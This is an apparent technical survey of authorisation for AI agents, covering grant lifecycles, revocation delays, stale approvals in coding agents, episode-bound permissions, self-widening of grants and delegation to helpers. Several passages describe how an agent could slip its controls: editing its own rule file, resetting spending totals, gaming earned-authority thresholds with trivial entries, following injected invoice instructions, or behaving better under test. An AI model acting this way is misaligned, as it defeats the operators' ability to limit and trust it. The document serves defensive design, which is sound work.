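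Progent's loss was much larger in this comparison, at nearly 12 points on AgentDojo. Shi and colleagues had found little or no loss in their own tests, which used other models, and that difference may explain much of the gap. Liao and colleagues ran Progent's official code, but they were testing a competing system.

All these tasks were short. Liao and colleagues have not tested TraceGrant on jobs that run for long periods, continue across sessions or involve several agents at once. A reconciliation that lasts for days could involve hundreds of entries, and each entry is another chance for a false refusal.

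### What a guarantee depends on

A deterministic check can guarantee that the agent stays within its record only if the agent has no route around the check. Shi and colleagues offer Progent as a proxy that users can place in front of an existing agent without changing its code. The proxy misses any tools built into the agent, but developers can cover those by adding Progent to the agent's code. An agent that can run commands and open any internet connection could also get around the check by sending its own request to the accounting system. Silverlock therefore sends all outgoing connections through the network checks.

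The agent also must not have a credential that works on such a route. In Silverlock's design, the model never receives the secret key that its token needs, so a planted instruction that made the model output everything in its context would not expose the key.

The check relies on descriptions of what each tool does, and these can be wrong. Surapani and colleagues distinguish between descriptions that are too vague, outdated or deliberately misleading. Zhou and Zhang propose that each tool come with a list of the resources it may access, the data it may send and to whom, and the changes it may make. Somebody would have to keep the list accurate, because an omission could let through an unauthorised effect and an effect listed by mistake could block permitted work.

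Under McGuinness's rule, every enforcement point must refuse a limit it cannot enforce, and must also refuse when it cannot read the current state of the grant. A fault in the system that stores grants would then stop every agent that depends on it. This gives operators a reason to make exceptions, and each exception weakens the guarantee. Even without a fault, a token already in use may still work briefly after a cancellation.

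Finally, the agent must be unable to change the record, the running totals, the rules or the list of approved tools. An agent that could reset its running total to zero could get around any limit on that total. A system can allow such changes by accident. For example, if a coding agent's harness kept its rules in a file in the project folder, the agent could edit them with the same tool it uses to edit the program.

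## When should a grant start, pause and end?

An enforcement point that works correctly can still allow the wrong actions if the record lists a grant as active after its job has ended. The record therefore needs a state that changes with the job, and the services that rely on it need to receive each change in time.

### Six states and the events between them

Hardt's exploratory AAuth Mission draft of April 2026 gives a grant six possible states.

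| State | Event that leads to it | Can the grant become active afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The agent submits a description of the task | Yes, if the approver accepts it |
| Active | The approver accepts the proposal, or someone resumes a suspended grant | It already is |
| Suspended | An administrator pauses the work | Yes |
| Completed | The agent, an administrator or an outside system reports that the task is finished | No |
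| Revoked | An administrator or a policy ends the grant permanently | No |
| Expired | The grant reaches its maximum duration | No |

Hardt offers this list as an illustration of what an administrator's tools could do, and implementers are free to build something else.

Of these states, McGuinness's core draft has only active, revoked and expired. It needs no proposed state because the server creates the record on approval, which is also when the grant starts. The invoice record has no start date, so an employee who wants the agent to begin on Monday should wait until Monday to approve the job.

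The lack of a completed state matters more. If the invoice agent finishes on 1 November, its record stays active until 31 December unless somebody revokes it, so the agent could keep getting tokens to post ledger entries for two months after the job ended. A company can avoid this by revoking each grant when the work is done, but then an auditor could not tell from the state alone whether the agent had finished or somebody had stopped it. McGuinness leaves completion, suspension and resumption to an optional companion draft. To make it safe to add such states, his core draft lets the server issue tokens only when the state is exactly "active", and software must treat a grant as inactive if it doesn't recognise the state.

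Hardt would also let other business systems end a grant. For example, if an agent is working on a support ticket, the ticketing system could report that the ticket has closed. He treats these reports as untrusted and wants the server to check where they came from. It seems sensible to demand better evidence for resuming than for stopping, because a false report of completion would only stop legitimate work, while a false instruction to resume would give authority back to an agent that somebody had paused for a reason.

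Pausing a grant is harder to build than ending it. If a risk team pauses the invoice agent's grant for an afternoon to review its postings, the server has to signal that the refusal is temporary, or the agent may abandon the job. The agent also needs a way to find out later that it can continue. By June 2026, Hardt's main protocol had only two states, active and terminated, on the reasoning that a long suspension is much the same as termination in practice. Hardt has kept revising the protocol, and version 11 is dated 25 September, so the states may have changed.

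*Mission-Bound AAuth Composition Profile* (2026), a post on McGuinness's blog, proposes a way to add pauses to AAuth. While a grant is paused, the server refuses requests with an error that means "suspended". The error includes the earliest time the grant might be active again, the longest time to wait (four hours in the example), and an address where the agent can check. The server can also send a notice when work may resume. If nobody resumes the grant within a set limit, it ends. Companies whose agents support only AAuth's two states could instead end the grant and create a successor, but it would have a new identifier, so an auditor would have to connect the two.

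A short pause may have no effect. In Hardt's April draft, tokens that the server has already issued stay valid during a suspension, so an agent with a fresh one-hour token could keep working through a 30-minute pause.

### A saved session is not permission

Harnesses make it easy to miss the end of a grant. They save sessions so that a long job can continue after a closed laptop, a crash or a move to another machine. A saved session can include the conversation, the agent's progress, its files, its connections to tools, any credentials that still work and the queue of next steps. McGuinness argues that resuming a session successfully shows only that the software survived. The permission may have ended in the meantime, and the saved files would not show this.

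In his example, somebody approves a coding agent to add passkey login, a way of signing in without a password, before a release freeze. The agent works for an hour, starts a helper to repair some tests and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge its changes into the shared code. A reviewer finds a risky change and freezes the branch, the separate copy of the code that holds the agent's work. The company revokes the approval in the system that manages approvals, but the revocation doesn't reach the harness. The next morning the harness restores the session, the helper finishes its retries, and the agent updates the pull request without permission.

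The case is hypothetical, and McGuinness gives no figures for how often similar cases occur. But it needs only two systems that don't communicate, with no attacker or software fault, and that is common enough in large companies to make the argument persuasive.

He thinks permission is better kept in tokens than in sessions. When a token expires, the agent has to return to the authorisation server, which can refuse to issue another. Developers build sessions to avoid these interruptions, so a session has no natural point for asking whether the work should continue.

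The remedy is for the session to hold the grant's identifier and for the harness to consult the record before it restarts anything. Based on the changes that McGuinness lists, the harness should find out:

- whether the grant is still active;
- whether anyone has narrowed its scope;
- whether the agent has used up its budget;
- whether the next planned step is still within the scope;
- whether the things the agent was working on have changed, as when a reviewer freezes a branch;
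- whether the user still wants the result, or a new risk has come to light;
- whether the grant still covers each queued action and each helper.

If the grant has ended, McGuinness wants the harness to cancel the queue and stop the helpers but keep the saved work. A person can then inspect that work, and the agent can resume it under a new grant.

If the harness cannot reach the server that holds the record, McGuinness would let it rely on a recent answer for a short time when the work is low-risk and reversible. He would have it stop for anything irreversible. An outage would then halt legitimate jobs, but the company would see the agents stop and could adjust the rules. It might never notice an agent that kept working after its permission had ended, because each action would look normal in the logs. Accepting these halts seems right for ledger entries, but less clearly right for an agent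 that only reads public web pages.

### How long a revoked grant keeps working

A check on resumption can't catch a revocation if the agent never pauses. In McGuinness's basic design, the accounting system checks the agent's token without contacting the authorisation server, so it accepts the token until it expires, even if the grant has been revoked. The tokens in his example last 300 seconds. If the server issues one at 14:00:00 and the finance director revokes the grant at 14:00:10, the token works for another 290 seconds. At one call a second, the agent could make 290 more calls, and if each posted an entry at the $500 limit, the entries would total $145,000.

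In general, with r for the agent's calls per second, L for the token's lifetime in seconds and a for its age at the moment of revocation, the number of further calls N is

```
N = r × (L − a)
```

If the revocation is equally likely to come at any point in the token's life, the average number of calls still possible afterwards is half the maximum, or 150 for a 300-second token at one call a second. An agent that waits for a language model before each call will often be slower, but a script it has written, or several helpers at once, could be much faster. With Hardt's one-hour token, the same revocation after ten seconds would leave time for 3,590 calls at one call a second.

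There are three main ways to shorten the delay. A server can issue tokens that expire sooner, a service can check the grant's state before it acts, or the server can notify services when the state changes. The figures below are for one agent that calls one service once a second, all day.

| Method | Requests to the server per day | Calls possible after revocation | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
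| 300-second tokens | 288 | Up to 300 | None beyond the basic design |
| 60-second tokens | 1,440 | Up to 60 | Five times as many tokens to issue |
| Status check before every call | 86,400, plus token requests | Only calls that have already passed the check | A delay on every call; work stops if the server fails |
| Status check, with each answer reused for 10 seconds | 8,640, plus token requests | Up to about 10 | Work stops soon after the server fails |
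| Pushed notices with 300-second tokens | 288, plus a notice to each service when the state changes | Those made before the notice arrives, or up to 300 if it gets lost | Every service has to receive notices and remember them |

Shorter tokens are the simplest choice because the accounting system doesn't have to change, but they can interfere with other limits. With 60-second tokens, the invoice grant's limit of 200 tokens would run out after 3 hours and 20 minutes of continuous work. Somebody would have to raise the limit to 1,000 to allow as much working time as 300-second tokens do.

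For status checks, McGuinness uses token introspection, an existing OAuth feature that lets a service check a token with the authorisation server. In his version, the server reports a token as active only if both the token and the grant are valid. If the grant has ended, the response includes the grant's state, so the accounting system can distinguish a cancelled job from a faulty token. Introspection is optional in his draft, and he leaves pushed notices to another companion document.

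A company can combine these methods. It could let the invoice agent read invoices with an ordinary token but require a status check for each posting. The agent reads far more than it posts, so this would remove most of the financial risk with a fraction of the 86,400 checks. Pushed notices make more sense when many agents use the same services and grants seldom change, provided that the tokens expire soon enough to limit the damage from a lost notice.

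### Approvals that coding agents keep

These designs assume that there is a grant to revoke. Many coding agents already in use have a looser arrangement, in which they ask the user before running a command and may offer to remember the answer. A remembered approval that still works after the reason for it has gone is residual authority.

*When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how eight coding agents store these decisions, mostly in releases from August and September 2026.

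| Agent | What it stores | How it matches a later action |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | A rule that allows an action | The first words of the command |
| Gemini CLI | A rule that allows an action | The command's name |
| Goose | A rule that allows an action | The tool's name |
| OpenCode | A rule that allows an action | The exact command |
| Cline | A setting | The type of ability |
| Continue | A setting | The policy for the tool |
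| OpenHands | An approval for the current session | No separate matching rule |
| Aider | A rule that refuses an action | The question it asked the user |

Agents differ in how much a lasting permission covers. On many computers, `chmod 644 note.txt` changes who may read or edit one file. If a user gives Gemini CLI lasting permission to run it, the agent stores a rule for `chmod` that also covers later `chmod` commands on other files. Goose stores only the name of the tool, so permission to use the shell, which runs typed commands, covers any command run through it.

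How long a decision lasts also varies. OpenHands applies an approval only within one conversation, and OpenCode only within one project. Codex saves its rules in a file that applies to later sessions and other projects. The file contains the start of the approved command but not the task, the project or the reason for approving it, so someone reading the rule later could not tell whether it was still needed.

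Broad rules accumulate quickly. Zhang and colleagues measured how many later actions would run without a prompt because of approvals given during earlier, ordinary coding tasks. After one task, Goose's stored approvals covered all the later actions that would otherwise have needed the user's consent. Gemini CLI's covered 12% after one task and 84% after 64. Codex and OpenCode, whose rules match more of the command, covered only 12% and 11% after 64 tasks.

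Stale approvals raised the success rate of attacks by an average of 24.9 percentage points in three of the agents, and by up to 35.1 points in controlled tests with six models. In those tests they made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 5 or Llama 3.3, which hardly ever attempted the harmful actions. Using a cautious model can therefore make the problem hard to see, but the approval stays in the file and still applies when the user switches to another model.

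Narrower matching reduced the risk but did not remove it. If a user approves a command that runs a script and somebody later rewrites the script, the old approval still matches the command, though the user never agreed to what it now does. Limiting each approval to the task it was given for removed the increase in the controlled tests, but users would have to approve the same harmless command again in every new task. Zhang and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent stores the facts that made the action acceptable and asks again only if one of them changes. They do not specify which facts a system would need to store for each kind of tool.

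### Ending a permission with the episode that needed it

Even a permission limited to one task can last far too long. The invoice agent might need the credit-note system for only ten minutes of a four-day job. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes that the system withdraw a temporary permission as soon as the episode that justified it ends. Its prototype for coding agents, PORTICO, uses a contract that exists before the task begins. The contract lists the permissions the agent has at the start, those it may request later and the events that end them.

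In the main example, an agent has to carry a new timeout setting from one file of a program into another:

1. At the start, the agent may use the first file, `src/api.py`, together with its test and the tool that runs tests.
2. The agent asks to read some notes about packaging. PORTICO refuses, because the contract never allows them.
3. The agent asks for the second file, `src/serialization.py`. The contract allows this on request, so PORTICO creates handles, which are temporary references that work only for this file, these operations and this episode.
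4. The agent uses the handles to read and edit the file.
5. The tests pass. The contract names this as the closing event, so PORTICO withdraws the handles and stops offering them to the agent.
6. The agent tries an old handle again, and PORTICO refuses before anything happens to the file.

Let V(t) be the set of permissions that the agent can use at turn t. If the episode behind a permission α closes at turn c, PORTICO has to ensure that

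```
α ∉ V(t)    for every t ≥ c
```

If the agent needs the file again, PORTICO can create a new permission with new handles, but only after a fresh, trusted event, such as a person's approval or the start of a new phase. The agent can't reopen the episode by explaining why it wants the file. PORTICO is less strict than Silverlock's Trust Ratchet, which never gives authority back during a task. The file's name may remain in the agent's context after the episode closes, but knowing it does not give the agent access.

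Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that made the same grants at the same moments but never withdrew them. PORTICO refused all ten attempts to reuse a permission after its episode had closed. The other system allowed all ten, as it was bound to do without withdrawal. The two systems completed tasks equally well. In a separate check, PORTICO blocked all six forbidden writes and the other system ran them all. These results are evidence that withdrawal works and need not reduce task completion, but they don't show how often an agent would reuse an old permission on its own.

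When Santos-Grueiro let the agent propose a wider range of actions under the same rules, no forbidden action ran, but blocked proposals rose from 67 to 84. Removing unusable options from the agent's view seems to reduce wasted effort as well as make the system safer.

PORTICO's guarantee holds only if every call passes through PORTICO, its catalogue correctly describes what each tool can do, and it processes a closing event before the agent's next call. If several agents were working at once, it would have to recheck a handle immediately before the action takes effect.

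The approach also depends on choosing a good closing event. Software can easily detect that tests have passed. For the invoice agent, the equivalent might be a supplier's statement matching the ledger, but some statements never will, and the permission would then stay open. A time limit would close it anyway, but might interrupt a difficult case.

### Queued actions and retries

An agent can prepare an action while its grant is active and carry it out after the grant has ended. In McGuinness's example, a security agent investigates a suspected breach. Another team resolves the breach at 4 p.m., but the agent continues until 6 p.m. because the harness queued more analysis when the alarm was first raised.

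Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes checking authority when a lasting change takes effect. The evidence that justified the change must still be fresh then and must refer to the same change. Suppose the invoice agent queues an adjustment at 4.55 p.m., the finance director cancels the job at 5 p.m. and the queue releases the adjustment at 5.10 p.m. A check made when the adjustment joined the queue would let it through, but a check on release would stop it. The check on release should also confirm that the invoice hasn't changed, because the supplier may have corrected it while the adjustment was waiting.

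Retries can also continue after a grant ends. If the director cancels the job while the outcome of a posting is still unknown, the enforcement point should refuse a second attempt, but somebody still has to find out whether the first one went through. In the individual draft *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*, Schrock (2026) points out that a signed token can't distinguish an operation that never reached the service from one whose outcome is unknown, and proposes a durable record that reserves part of the budget before an action and reconciles it afterwards. A company would have to keep such a record open after the grant ended, with permission to look up the result but not to post anything.

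Cancellation can also leave work half done. If a correction needs two ledger entries and the job is cancelled after the agent has posted only one, the agent no longer has the authority to post the other or reverse the first. The company could let the agent finish any pair of entries it had begun, or give the clean-up to an accountant. Either would work, but the company should decide before the job starts, because a director who cancels a job in a hurry is unlikely to check for unfinished pairs.

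### Schedules and departures

A scheduled agent starts work when no user is present, so its authority must already exist. A person could approve the schedule, with a fixed scope and an end date, and let software create a short grant for each run. A single grant that stays active all year would be easier, but the agent would then hold its permissions between runs, when it has nothing to do. Silverlock's nightly reconciliation agent gets ten minutes per run, or about 61 hours of authority a year, compared with 8,760 for a grant that is always active. The approved schedule is itself a standing permission, so it also needs an owner and a review date.

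The owner may leave while the agent is still working. In another of McGuinness's examples, a manager lets an agent use her calendar, write to suppliers and draft approvals in her name for a three-week project. She leaves the company in the second week. The personnel department removes her own access and forwards her email, but the agent's session and stored credentials still work, so it continues to act for someone who no longer has any authority to delegate.

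In McGuinness's draft, an employee's departure does not by itself change the state of a grant. A person or a policy has to revoke it, so a company would need to connect its personnel system to the authorisation server. The draft also fixes the names of the user and the approver at approval, so a successor can't take over the old record and has to approve a new one. This is inconvenient in the middle of a project, but it forces a current employee to review the scope and accept responsibility for it.

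Ending a grant as soon as its approver leaves would sometimes be excessive. If an administrator approved the invoice job for a clerk and then left, the clerk would still need the reconciliation and still have the authority to request it. Suspending the grant briefly would give the company time to name a new approver. If the clerk left, the case for ending the grant would be much stronger, because the agent's authority came from the clerk's.

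### The cost of asking again

All these checks could mean many questions for the user. If the invoice agent had to ask a clerk to confirm each of 500 ledger entries, and she spent 20 seconds on each, she would lose about two hours and 47 minutes. A question at 2 a.m. might stop the job until she arrived at work. People who answer the same question hundreds of times may also stop reading it.

Software can do most of the checks without a person. It can read the record before every posting, compare an invoice with the version the agent saw, and confirm that the approver still works at the company. It needs to notify the clerk only when one of those facts has changed in a way that her earlier approval did not cover. If a reconciliation goes to plan, she might approve the job once and hear nothing more until it is finished. If a supplier comes under legal review halfway through, the system should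 pause that supplier's entries and ask her or her manager whether to continue.

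## May an agent create or widen a grant?

A long job will sometimes need authority that nobody thought to include in the grant. For example, the invoice agent might find that the ledger shows a payment of $4,300 against an invoice for $4,120. A bank statement would show which figure is right, but the grant doesn't cover bank statements. The agent notices this gap first and may be able to explain it better than anyone at the company, but that alone doesn't mean it should be able to widen the grant itself.

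"Creating or widening a grant" could refer to any of four acts, and they carry very different risks.

| Act | Example from the invoice job | Effect on the most the agent could ever do | May the agent decide alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing a grant | It asks to read bank statements | None | Yes |
| Passing a narrower grant to a helper | It lets a helper read August's invoices | None | Yes, if the record allows sharing |
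| Using more authority beneath a fixed ceiling | Its limit per entry rises from $100 to $500, the ceiling that the approver set | None | Only on conditions the approver accepted in advance |
| Raising the ceiling | Its limit rises to $700, or it gains access to bank statements | Increases it | No |

There is little reason to forbid an agent from proposing a new or wider grant, because a proposal does not give it any authority. *AgentBetta* (Babu, 2026) describes a system that starts an agent with few tools and permissions and adds more when a check of its work fails. The system may predict that extra authority would help and request it, but it cannot approve the request. It is harder to decide whether an agent's own judgement should ever be enough to increase its authority, and if so, up to what limit.

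### The argument against self-authorisation

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, argue that a system must not let an agent's stated need determine its authority. Their case has three premises:

1. The agent benefits from a wider grant.
2. The agent's own session often produces the evidence that it needs more authority or has earned it.
3. Hostile text can change what the agent claims to need.

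If these claims are true, a grant that an agent can widen does not firmly limit that agent when it makes a mistake or follows an attacker's instructions.

An agent can benefit from a wider grant without wanting anything, because developers judge agents largely by the tasks they finish, and a wider grant makes most tasks easier to finish. The company bears the consequences of any misuse. An employee who asks for a higher spending limit is in a similar position, and companies still give employees a good deal of discretion. But supervision, professional duties and the prospect of losing a job or a reputation also restrain employees, as Shajari (2026) points out in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*. An agent has no job or reputation to lose. The premise about benefit is still the least secure, because a well-trained agent might give proper weight to the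 company's risks, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

A record of accepted entries may be poor evidence that an agent can handle a higher limit. Suppose the invoice agent starts with a limit of $100 per entry, and the limit rises to $500 once the accounting system has accepted 50 entries. The agent could reach the higher limit by posting 50 corrections of one cent each, and the company would have learned nothing about how it handles a $450 entry. This could happen without any planning by the agent, since a quarter full of rounding errors would produce the same history. Zhang and Zhang add that competence is not evidence of resistance to attack. An agent could post accurate entries for a month and then follow an instruction hidden in the next invoice.

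A successful run also does not show that the agent needed every permission it had. After AgentBetta succeeded at a task, Babu reduced one part of AgentBetta's configuration and ran the task again. The result still passed verification in 56.41% of these trials. The parts reduced included the model and the amount of context as well as tools and permissions, so the figure does not measure excess permissions alone.

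Hostile text can mislead an agent into requesting access it doesn't need. A supplier could write on an invoice that accountants must check the amount against the payroll file. If the agent treats this as a real requirement, it will request the file, and a system that grants whatever the agent reports needing will approve the request. In the Progent tests, a newer model resisted most attacks even without a defence. But a successful attack on the decision to widen a grant does more damage than one on a single action, because the wider scope applies to everything the agent does afterwards.

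### What the agent knows, and what waiting costs

A good reply to this argument is that the agent often knows better than anyone else what the task needs. Zhang and Zhang themselves show that an approver can't settle what a task needs at the start. If a coding agent's test program is replaced by one that sends its results to an outside server, the same task needs network access. If a local tool replaces an online one, it needs less access. The need can also change when the agent stays the same, as when it finishes testing a program and has to publish it.

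Babu's results give the reply some further support, because a system like AgentBetta could write useful requests. When a task failed, AgentBetta used the evidence from verification to identify what the configuration lacked. Everything it reported missing was in fact missing (a precision of 1.000), but it overlooked some deficiencies, and its combined score for precision and completeness (macro-F1) was 0.819.

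However, as Xu found, a task may have no single smallest grant. In Zhang and Zhang's example, one plan needs a local secret and another needs an outside service. The agent can report accurately what its chosen plan requires, but choosing between the plans means choosing which risk the company takes. The agent's knowledge of the task is a reason to let it propose grants and to take its proposals seriously, but not to let it decide, because that knowledge gives it no special insight into which risk to take.

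The other objection is that constant requests will stall useful work. Zhang and Zhang accept that a narrow, fixed grant will eventually stop an agent from finishing, or make the user confirm one request after another. How often this happens depends on the job. In the Progent tests, few policy updates would have widened the agent's authority, so software could have handled the rest without a person. AgentBetta reached 91.38% verified success on its main benchmark with a median of zero tools, compared with five for a configuration that had everything. This is limited reassurance, because at least half the tasks ran with no tools and were probably much simpler than a reconciliation. The systems also ranked differently on accuracy when Babu repeated the comparison with another family of models.

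An agent can often keep working while it waits. The invoice agent could set aside the disputed payment and continue with the other invoices, so waiting until morning for an answer to a 2 a.m. request would delay only one correction. An agent trying to contain a live break-in may have nothing else to do while it waits. For that job, the company should agree a higher ceiling beforehand, because letting the agent raise its own ceiling would remove the limit just when hostile text is most likely.

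Under this argument, a decision to create or widen a grant must depend on something the agent can neither produce nor alter. This doesn't establish that a person must make every decision. A second model might meet the condition, depending on what it reads and how reliable its approvals are.

### Earning authority beneath a ceiling

Zhang and Zhang propose a compromise in which an agent can earn more authority, but only up to a ceiling that the user fixes when issuing the grant. The grant also sets the authority that is active at the start, the evidence needed for an increase and the kinds of change to the agent that the grant can survive. If B is the ceiling and Q(t) is the authority proposed at time t, the active authority P(t) is

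```
P(t) = Q(t) ∩ B
```

The agent can give up authority at any time. Any other change needs the specified evidence, including one that exchanges the power to post entries for the power to send email. In the invoice job, the ceiling might be $500 per entry and the starting limit $100. With that evidence, the limit could rise to $500. If the agent then proposed $700, the formula would still give $500, and only a new grant from the user could allow more.

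The protection from the lower limit depends on who supplies the evidence. If the agent can produce all of it, as with the 50 one-cent corrections, the company should assume that a hostile agent can reach $500. The $100 limit may still reduce the damage from honest mistakes, but it protects against a hostile agent only if every route to $500 requires something the agent cannot supply. Zhang and Zhang's examples include a person's countersignature, an external attestation and an evaluation that the agent cannot run on itself. In the invoice job, the financial controller could check a random sample of entries and sign the increase herself. A waiting period would also hold a hostile agent to $100, but only until the period ended.

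Zhang and Zhang note that guidance for companies commonly recommends giving agents more autonomy as they build a record of good performance, and accept this below a fixed ceiling. But if good performance can remove the last ceiling, the company can guarantee only that the agent's autonomy will not exceed the highest level it could reach through its own conduct, whatever its level today.

Active authority also tends to rise and stay high, because past evidence doesn't disappear. Zhang and Zhang suggest removing any permission that the agent has not used for a set number of steps. That reduces how much authority is usually active but doesn't lower the maximum, since the agent could earn the permission back the same way it first did.

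They prove that changes to an agent cannot take its effects beyond the ceilings the user has issued. The main step is a chain of subsets:

```
actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ active authority ⊆ ceiling
```

The proof assumes that no action can bypass the monitor, that the agent cannot alter the monitor, that helpers never receive more authority than their parents, and that the monitor's description of an action covers everything the action does. Zhang and Zhang give an example in which the last assumption fails. A harness loads a new network tool without notifying the monitor, and when the agent then runs its usual tests, the results go to an outside server. The monitor has applied its rules correctly, but to an outdated view of the agent, and this can happen any number of times.

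A grant can be suspended even if every action would remain within scope and below the ceiling. For example, if the user approved an agent that ran on one provider's model and the operator switches to another provider, the grant can require the monitor to suspend it. Zhang and Zhang have not tested their design. They say a first study should measure, among other things, how often harmless changes would suspend a grant and how often users would have to approve one again.

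### The trading prototype

Shajari built and tested a related design. The system first checks whether a piece of evidence is still valid and whether it applies to current conditions. For example, a trading agent's good results in calm markets would remain valid during a crash, but they would be much less useful for predicting what the agent will do. The system then works out which claims the evidence supports, and a policy converts those claims into a level of authority within the limit set by the user.

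A counter called the epoch increases by one each time the agent's authority changes. Each approval includes the epoch in which the system issued it, so software can refuse an approval from an earlier epoch.

Shajari tested the system on an open-source trading program with a simulated broker.

| Test | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Actions outside the grant | The agent requested an options order and a new kind of derivative trade | The system refused both |
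| Unfamiliar market | The market left the conditions that the evidence covered, while the agent stayed the same | The order limit fell from $10,000 to $1,000 and live trading stopped; both recovered when the market did |
| Two policies | A cautious policy and a more tolerant one used the same evidence | The cautious one allowed $1,000 and no live trading; the tolerant one allowed $5,000 with live trading |
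| Irrelevant change | The dashboard's colour theme changed | Authority and epoch stayed the same |
| Old approval | The agent's authority shrank after the system had approved an order | The system refused the order and made no calls to the broker |

In the market test, the user's ceiling was $30,000 throughout. The policy never allowed the agent more than a third of it, and the agent could only propose orders while the lower limit applied.

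These software tests used scenarios that Shajari designed, so they are evidence that the prototype follows its rules, but not that the rules suit real markets. They also didn't test the central idea of earned authority, because the agent's authority fell and then returned to its earlier level but never grew as a result of good work. Nobody has yet shown for either design that a growing record of good work can safely justify a higher limit.

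Shajari says an agent may request more authority, and its recorded behaviour may count in its favour, but it may not decide whether the evidence for its request is sufficient. That evidence should come from, or be confirmed by, sources the agent does not control, such as protected logs, hidden tests, risk software and human reviewers. These sources don't all have to belong to separate organisations.

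Even evidence from an independent source could mislead. An agent that can distinguish a test from real work may behave better during the test, and Shajari says the model does not account for this. Success in simulated trading also reveals little about how an agent would respond to a failing broker or an irreversible loss. A company could begin with small, reversible real transactions, but a clean record on $50 transactions would still be weak evidence of how the agent would handle $5,000 ones.

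### A new record for a wider grant

In McGuinness's design, the agent cannot earn authority beyond the approved set. A wider grant needs a new approval, which creates a successor record because the existing record's scope is fixed.

For the disputed $4,300 payment, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The agent submits a revised task that includes reading statements for the account that pays suppliers. It continues with other invoices under the first record.
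2. The authorisation server works out a new authority set from the revised task.
3. The server confirms that the employee for whom the agent works may read those statements. If she may not, the server has to refuse.
4. The approver reviews the full authority set, including the two powers that the agent already holds, and accepts or rejects it.
5. If she accepts, the server creates the successor, and the company revokes the first record.

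The two records would compare as follows.

| Field | First record | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| `id` | A random string | A new random string |
| `authority_set` | Read third-quarter invoices; post entries of up to $500 | The same two entries; read statements for one bank account |
| `approval_event_id` | Identifies the first approval | Identifies the second approval |
| `authority_hash` and `intent_hash` | Fingerprints of the original scope and task | New fingerprints, because both have changed |
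| `state` | Revoked once the successor is ready | Active |

The approver should check the dates on the new entry. Copying the invoice limits would let the agent read only statements issued from 1 July to 30 September. Banks usually issue September's statement in October, so the agent would soon need a third record to read it.

A successor record can also reset limits by accident. Suppose the company has capped the whole job at $2,000 and the agent has already posted $1,500. If the successor starts counting from zero, the agent can post another $2,000, bringing the total to $3,500. The company should therefore carry the $1,500 forward. It should do the same for the limit on the number of tokens. An auditor will also need the first record's identifier to follow the job across records.

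The company could have avoided the second approval by including bank statements in the ceiling from the start and keeping that access inactive until the agent supplied evidence of a mismatch. But the agent, or a supplier with a false invoice, could probably produce that evidence, so the company would have to assume that a compromised agent could read the statements. For confidential records that the job may never need, a new approval seems worth the delay. If only one payment is in doubt, an accountant could look it up, and the agent would not need a wider grant.

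### Narrower grants for helpers

Letting an agent create helpers is much safer, provided that each helper receives only part of what the agent already has. Zhang and Zhang stress that permission to create a helper is not permission to give it everything. Its grant must fit within both the parent's grant and the subtask:

```
helper's grant ≤ parent's grant ⊓ subtask
```

Here ⊓ means what the two have in common, or the lower of two numerical limits. If the agent may read third-quarter invoices until 31 December and the subtask is to check August's invoices by 5 November, the helper may read August's invoices until 5 November. If the subtask lasted until 15 January, the helper's grant would still end on 31 December, because it cannot outlast the parent agent's grant. Zhang and Zhang's model limits the number of actions instead of setting an end date, but they say a system could use both.

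An authorisation server can enforce these limits by applying the subset rule before it issues the helper's token. An agent can also narrow a token without contacting the server, if the token's format allows it to add limits but not remove them. One such format, called a macaroon, uses a chain of hashes:

```
t0 = H(k, grant identifier)
t1 = H(t0, "read invoices only")
t2 = H(t1, "issued in August")
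```

H is a hash that takes a secret and some text, and only the checking service knows the first secret, k. The agent holds t1. It adds the August limit by calculating t2, then gives the helper t2, the identifier and the text of both limits. The helper can add a further limit by hashing again, but it can't remove the August limit, because it would need t1, which it can't calculate from t2. The service recomputes the chain from k and accepts a request only if the last value matches and the request satisfies every limit, so adding a limit can never widen what the grant allows.

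The agent must not share t1, and the service must be able to interpret every limit in the token. The server may also have no record of the helper, which makes the helper harder to audit or stop. A company that wants a complete list of helpers should make agents request each token from the server.

A depth limit stops helpers from creating further helpers indefinitely. Each token can carry the number of levels still allowed, and a helper's token carries one fewer than its creator's. But a depth limit does not cap the total number of helpers. The invoice record allows two levels of helpers for reading invoices, so if each agent created ten, there would be 10 + 100 = 110 helpers. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) therefore includes separate limits on depth, the number of descendants and how much may run at once.

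Spending limits have the same problem. Five helpers could each spend the agent's full $2,000, so they need to draw on one shared balance. Zhang and Zhang's proof would not prevent this overspending, because it concerns which effects are possible, not how often they happen.

Separate grants can also combine in harmful ways. Zhang and Zhang require every action to be valid under a single grant, so a helper cannot combine parts of two grants to justify one action. But one helper could still read a bank statement and pass the text to another, which could include it in an email to a supplier, with both actions within scope. Preventing this leak requires tracking where information came from, which their proof does not cover.

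When the company cancels the agent's grant, the agent's helpers should lose their authority too. The simplest method is to put the original grant's identifier in every token and check that grant's state before each action. To stop one helper and everything it created while leaving the rest running, the system also needs a record of each helper's parent. Zhu and Wang's design treats a new agent as one kind of acquired resource, and a resource is usable only while everything it derives from is active. The system checks this at each use, so revoking one link cuts off everything below it without anyone having to find each descendant. Work already in progress is harder to stop. Shajari cites research on blocking cancelled work at every service it could affect and accounting for all the queues that might still carry it.

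### Accounts, keys and computers that an agent acquires

An agent can also gain authority without requesting a wider grant. Suppose the invoice agent cannot read some scanned invoices and signs up for a free trial of a text-recognition service, which gives it a key. The authorisation record has not changed and the agent has spent nothing, but it can now send company documents to another business. The key may also keep working after the reconciliation ends.

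Zhu and Wang argue that approving a purchase is different from approving what the provider delivers. In their example, an agent is allowed to spend $20 on one isolated, read-only computer. The payment is correct, but the computer comes with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks. Every check on the transaction passes, yet the agent ends up with far more power than anyone intended. Some cloud services already guard against part of this. AWS, for instance, requires one permission to launch a computer and another to attach a particular role to it.

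Zhu and Wang propose a general process, run by a broker between the agent and its providers:

1. The agent proposes an acquisition, and the broker checks it against the grant.
2. The broker reserves any money or other resources that the acquisition will use.
3. It sends the order with a unique identifier, so that a retry does not create a second order.
4. It puts whatever the provider returns in quarantine, where the agent cannot use it.
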